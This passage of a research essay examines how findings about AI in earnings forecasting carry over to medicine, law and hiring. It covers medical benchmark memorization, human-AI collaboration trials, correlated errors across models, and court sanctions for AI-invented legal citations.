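Adams (2026), in *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, argues that banks would regret cutting analyst jobs. One bank's chief executive told Adams that AI could now do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, and concluded that banks need fewer analysts. Another chief executive planned to hire twice as many analysts if AI made them twice as productive. Adams thinks cutting jobs would raise profits now but leave banks short of experienced people later, since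 juniors learn judgment by doing the work. A chief executive who cuts jobs in 2027 may have left by 2037, when the shortage would show. Adams coaches people who want jobs in finance, and so has an interest in banks hiring more of them.

The article also covers investment banking, where "analysts" are the most junior staff and prepare deals. Junior staff in research departments serve a similar apprenticeship. They build the spreadsheet behind a forecast and learn where it tends to go wrong, for example when it mixes one quarter's GAAP earnings with the next quarter's adjusted earnings. Someone who has made that mistake is more likely to spot it in an AI model's draft.

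The employment figures don't yet show a collapse. Adams cites a PwC study of 2.4 million US entry-level jobs, in which those most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills traditionally expected of senior staff. Openings for these roles grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while other entry-level openings fell by 10%. The figures cover the whole economy and predate the strongest models of 2026. They suggest employers were asking more of beginners, which could be a problem if beginners have had less practice.

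Nobody has shown that analysts trained with AI are worse at finding its mistakes. The experiments on explanations make this plausible, because explanations helped people reject a model's wrong answers on easy decisions but not on hard ones. But people who use the models every day may learn their typical errors better than older colleagues do. A bank could find out by giving the same drafts, with planted errors, to analysts who learned to build forecasts by hand and to analysts who started with AI.

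## Which findings hold in medicine, law and hiring

Medicine, law and hiring each lack some of the features that make earnings forecasts so easy to check:

| Feature | Earnings forecasts | Medicine | Law | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outcome | Reported earnings, within months | Often no definitive test | Yes for whether a cited case exists, rarely for whether advice was good | Only for people hired, often after years |
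| Repeated cases | Thousands a year | Many, but records are private | Many, each with its own facts | Many applicants, few per job |
| Public human benchmark | The consensus | Exam scores, but not doctors' daily diagnoses | None for advice | None |
| Penalty for error | Share price moves | Harm to the patient, sometimes a lawsuit | A lost case or a court sanction | A bad hire costs money, a wrong rejection usually costs the firm nothing it can see |

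The lack of a known outcome to check judgments against matters most. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied radiologists reading chest X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the pooled opinions of five experienced specialists on each patient as the right answer. An accurate radiologist in its data is therefore one who agrees with those five. Accuracy is even harder to measure in hiring, because a firm finds out how the people it hired turned out, but not how those it rejected would have done.

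### Exam scores and skill

Back-tests flatter models in medicine too, although the form of the question seems to inflate scores more than memory does.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested language models on 3,076 questions from four public medical question sets. The best models scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing exam, against 87% for human experts. They then hid the answer choices on three of the sets and had another model grade the free-text answers. The average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

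The fall in scores without answer choices somewhat overstates the problem. Some questions, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a type of tooth, make no sense without the choices, and the human scores come from exams that included them. But doctors usually have to diagnose patients without a list of possible answers. Language models forecasting earnings had a similar weakness, doing better when asked for the direction of the change than for the amount.

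To test whether models had memorized the questions, the researchers showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%. With the choices visible, models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Even if memory explained that whole gap, it would add only about 2 points to the best model's score. The true effect would be smaller if easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which is probably the case. But a model might remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

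Tests on new cases avoid some of this uncertainty. *LiveMedBench* (Li, 2026) collected clinical cases from online medical communities every week and compared each model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on the later cases, and the best model scored 39.2% overall. GPT-4 similarly lost accuracy on earnings releases from after its cutoff. But most models would also have done worse if the later cases happened to be harder. *EarlyDx* (2026) found weaker signs of memory when it had models continue hospital radiology reports that stopped halfway. The longest run of matching text was twelve tokens, which could be standard phrasing.

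Memorization is also less of a problem in medicine. Memorizing Kodak's share price in July 2020 doesn't help a model predict next week's price, but memorizing how a rare disease was diagnosed in 2015 can help it diagnose a new patient, as it would help a doctor.

Exam scores can't show what happens when clinicians get an AI tool. One trial randomly assigned groups of participants, rather than individual patients, to care with or without advice from a language model. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the advice did not change how often patients with a fever received antibiotics, perhaps because the habit is ingrained. Across all patients, savings on antibiotics still exceeded the cost of running the model. Clinicians also don't always use the tools available to them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that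 clinicians at Penda Health, a group of 16 clinics, used the first version of an AI assistant in only about 60% of visits.

In law, the available evidence concerns invented material more than memorized tests. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still produced invented content 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 test cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though vendors have advertised such tools as free of it. No one has tested whether contaminated tests inflate the scores of hiring models, and doing so would require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

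### When a person and a model work together

The finding that AI help doesn't reliably improve people's performance is at least as well supported outside finance as within it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to MIT Sloan. It tended to help where people outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, as The Living Library notes, so most tested older kinds of AI.

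Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists and varied what each saw besides the X-ray: an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average accuracy, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. Their estimates got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. According to the researchers, this happened because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its estimate as separate evidence, even though both estimates were based on the same X-ray.

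The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is more damaging. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even before the X-ray, and a radiologist who notices a shadow raises them to three to one. The AI also gives odds of three to one. If the two had used separate evidence, the combined odds would be nine to one. But if both reacted to the same shadow, the odds are still about three to one, and a radiologist who believes they are nine to one is far too sure. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight can only waste some of its value, while double counting can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

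According to calculations in a radiology study, it would be best to give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. An analyst and a model often work from the same accounts, so analysts could make the same mistake as the radiologists and treat the AI's judgment as independent of their own.

Trials with language models have had mixed results. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Another trial, described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, tested 92 physicians on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

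A more structured way of working did better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and a custom GPT system first assessed each case separately, and the system then wrote a comparison of the two assessments. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% if they gave their own first, and 75% if they used ordinary resources. Giving their own opinion first therefore didn't help. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it, so there is no sign that the clinicians' input improved on the AI's own performance.

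Experience and presentation also matter. The radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* showed no clear gain from a language model's standard advice (5 points, with a margin of error from −1.8 to 11.8), but the format of the advice made a large difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report a benefit for students, who have less knowledge of their own to combine with the advice.

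Combining human and AI judgments works best when a calculation does the combining. Researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and models on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and models were more accurate than groups of only one or the other, because the two made different mistakes, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Cao and colleagues also used a statistical model to combine human and AI forecasts of share prices. A person who brings separate information therefore seems worth including, but it may be better to have a formula combine that person's judgment with the model's than to ask the person to do it.

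Nearly all of this evidence is medical. Lawyers and recruiters may be better or worse than radiologists at combining their own judgment with a model's. The same study design could test this by showing recruiters a CV alone, with a model's rating, or with interview notes.

### Models that make the same mistake

The finding that models share errors clearly holds outside finance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in two public leaderboards and a hiring task. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more. More accurate models also made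 more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, which supports what Ross and colleagues concluded from only seven models.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a class of students would also tend to choose the tempting ones.

Medical questions show the same pattern, although some of the answer keys may be wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions that all twelve of their models missed according to the keys, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. They then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the keys. It flagged 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have agreed because they were right. But Opus could share the other models' mistakes, and no doctors checked these keys.

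A vote among the twelve models scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best single model. The best committee of four, chosen after the results were known, gained only 1.1 points at about three times the cost. Majority voting also did not improve the share recommendations that Zhang collected.

*ClinEdge* (2026) used real patient cases chosen for their difficulty. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the seven AI systems tested picked the same wrong option. Six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who needed non-surgical treatment. Eleven hard cases can't establish a general error rate, but they show that a hospital can't assume a second model will catch the first one's mistake.

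Agreement among several answers from one model is also weak evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question, apparently from the same model. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three sets of medical questions and 79% of the time on a harder set. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it evidence for another answer changed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Most wrong answers still did not change, but looking up contrary evidence seems more useful than asking the same model to think again.

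The number of independent opinions a group of models provides varies with the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used to judge other models' answers. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, compared with about two in the trading simulations. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges.

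A doctor and a model may also make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model trained on medical text written by people may absorb the shortcuts that mislead doctors, and advises hospitals to measure how much their errors overlap on the same cases.

In hiring, the same error can affect the same applicant at many firms. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. If all the firms used the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicant did not suit the job.

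The researchers also simulated a market in which each firm hired one person. When the firms shared a model, the applicants who got jobs went to firms they preferred, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. The firms did worst in this case, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts, and the best applicants were less likely to be hired. The firms did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen models, but their accuracy more than made up for this.

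"Best" here means best according to people who rated the CVs by hand. Nobody observed how the applicants would have done in the jobs, so the simulation shows how shared models distribute interviews but not how well they pick employees.

### Signing without checking

Lawyers sign what they file and must check it, much as analysts certify their reports. Courts have recorded many cases in which lawyers did not check their filings.

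In *Payne v. State* (2026), a prosecutor and a trial judge both let citation errors through. The prosecutor used AI to draft a brief opposing a new trial for a woman serving a life sentence for murder, then largely drafted the order in which the judge denied the new trial. The Supreme Court of Georgia found nine citations in the order to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor admitted that nobody had independently verified the AI's citations. The court cancelled the order, barred lawyers for either side from drafting the new one, and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

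Other lawyers have had to explain AI citation errors to a court. A Cleveland lawyer cited four invented cases. When ordered to produce them, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other cases, and admitted only after questioning at a hearing that the four could not be found. The lawyer received a $7,500 penalty, and in November 2026 Ohio's Supreme Court suspended the lawyer indefinitely for this and for neglecting other clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said the brief had arrived at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers in the case had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

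Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions, which contained 2,334 by late November 2026. The version he had published by May also included the case of a Québec arbitrator whose award was annulled because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't regard invented citations as a major problem.

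Late reporting may explain part of the decline. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But at the end of December 2025 the database held only an estimated 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore seems to have found about 230 of the earlier cases after that date. If cases found later raised the count for the third quarter of 2026 by 25%, it would exceed the first quarter's present count.

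Invented cases are also the easiest error to catch, since anyone with a legal database can look for them. A real case cited for a point it doesn't support takes longer to detect. The Georgia order contained both kinds of error. Better models could reduce invented cases without doing much about misused real ones.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. This is partly because most American law firms are small. But it also fits the FactSet study, where analysts in small teams lost the most accuracy, and a lawyer working alone has nobody to check a draft. Several cases involved tools from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis, so buying a specialist product did not fully protect firms.

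These figures don't show how often lawyers fail to check AI output, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. They do show that a signature and a professional duty are not enough to prevent that failure. In law, an opponent also wants to find the error, as the city of Cleveland's lawyers did. That protection is weaker when both sides rely on AI. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). Nobody has tested whether doctors and recruiters check AI output more carefully than lawyers before approving it, and they rarely have an opponent looking for mistakes.

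### No opponent trading against the diagnosis

Some differences make AI advice more useful outside finance. An accurate earnings forecast makes money only if other investors don't already expect the same result, whereas a correct diagnosis helps the patient even if every hospital uses the same model. A medical model therefore doesn't have to beat the best doctors to be valuable. It may be enough to bring an ordinary clinic closer to their level, and trading agents' failure to earn alpha is little reason to doubt that a model can do this.

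Shared errors also can't spread through prices as they do in finance. In August 2007, funds that sold shares pushed prices down and forced similar funds to sell too, but one hospital's misdiagnosis doesn't make another hospital's patients sicker. Hiring is closer to finance in this respect, since firms compete for the same applicants.

The drawback is that errors can stay hidden. The funds knew within days that something was wrong, but a model that misses the same rare fracture everywhere might do so for years before anyone notices. Hospitals could look for such errors by sending a random sample of cases to specialists who haven't seen the AI's answer. Firms could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom their model had rejected, and hire some of them. These checks would take a little time and lead to an occasional poor hire, but they would supply some of the outcomes that earnings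 forecasters get automatically.
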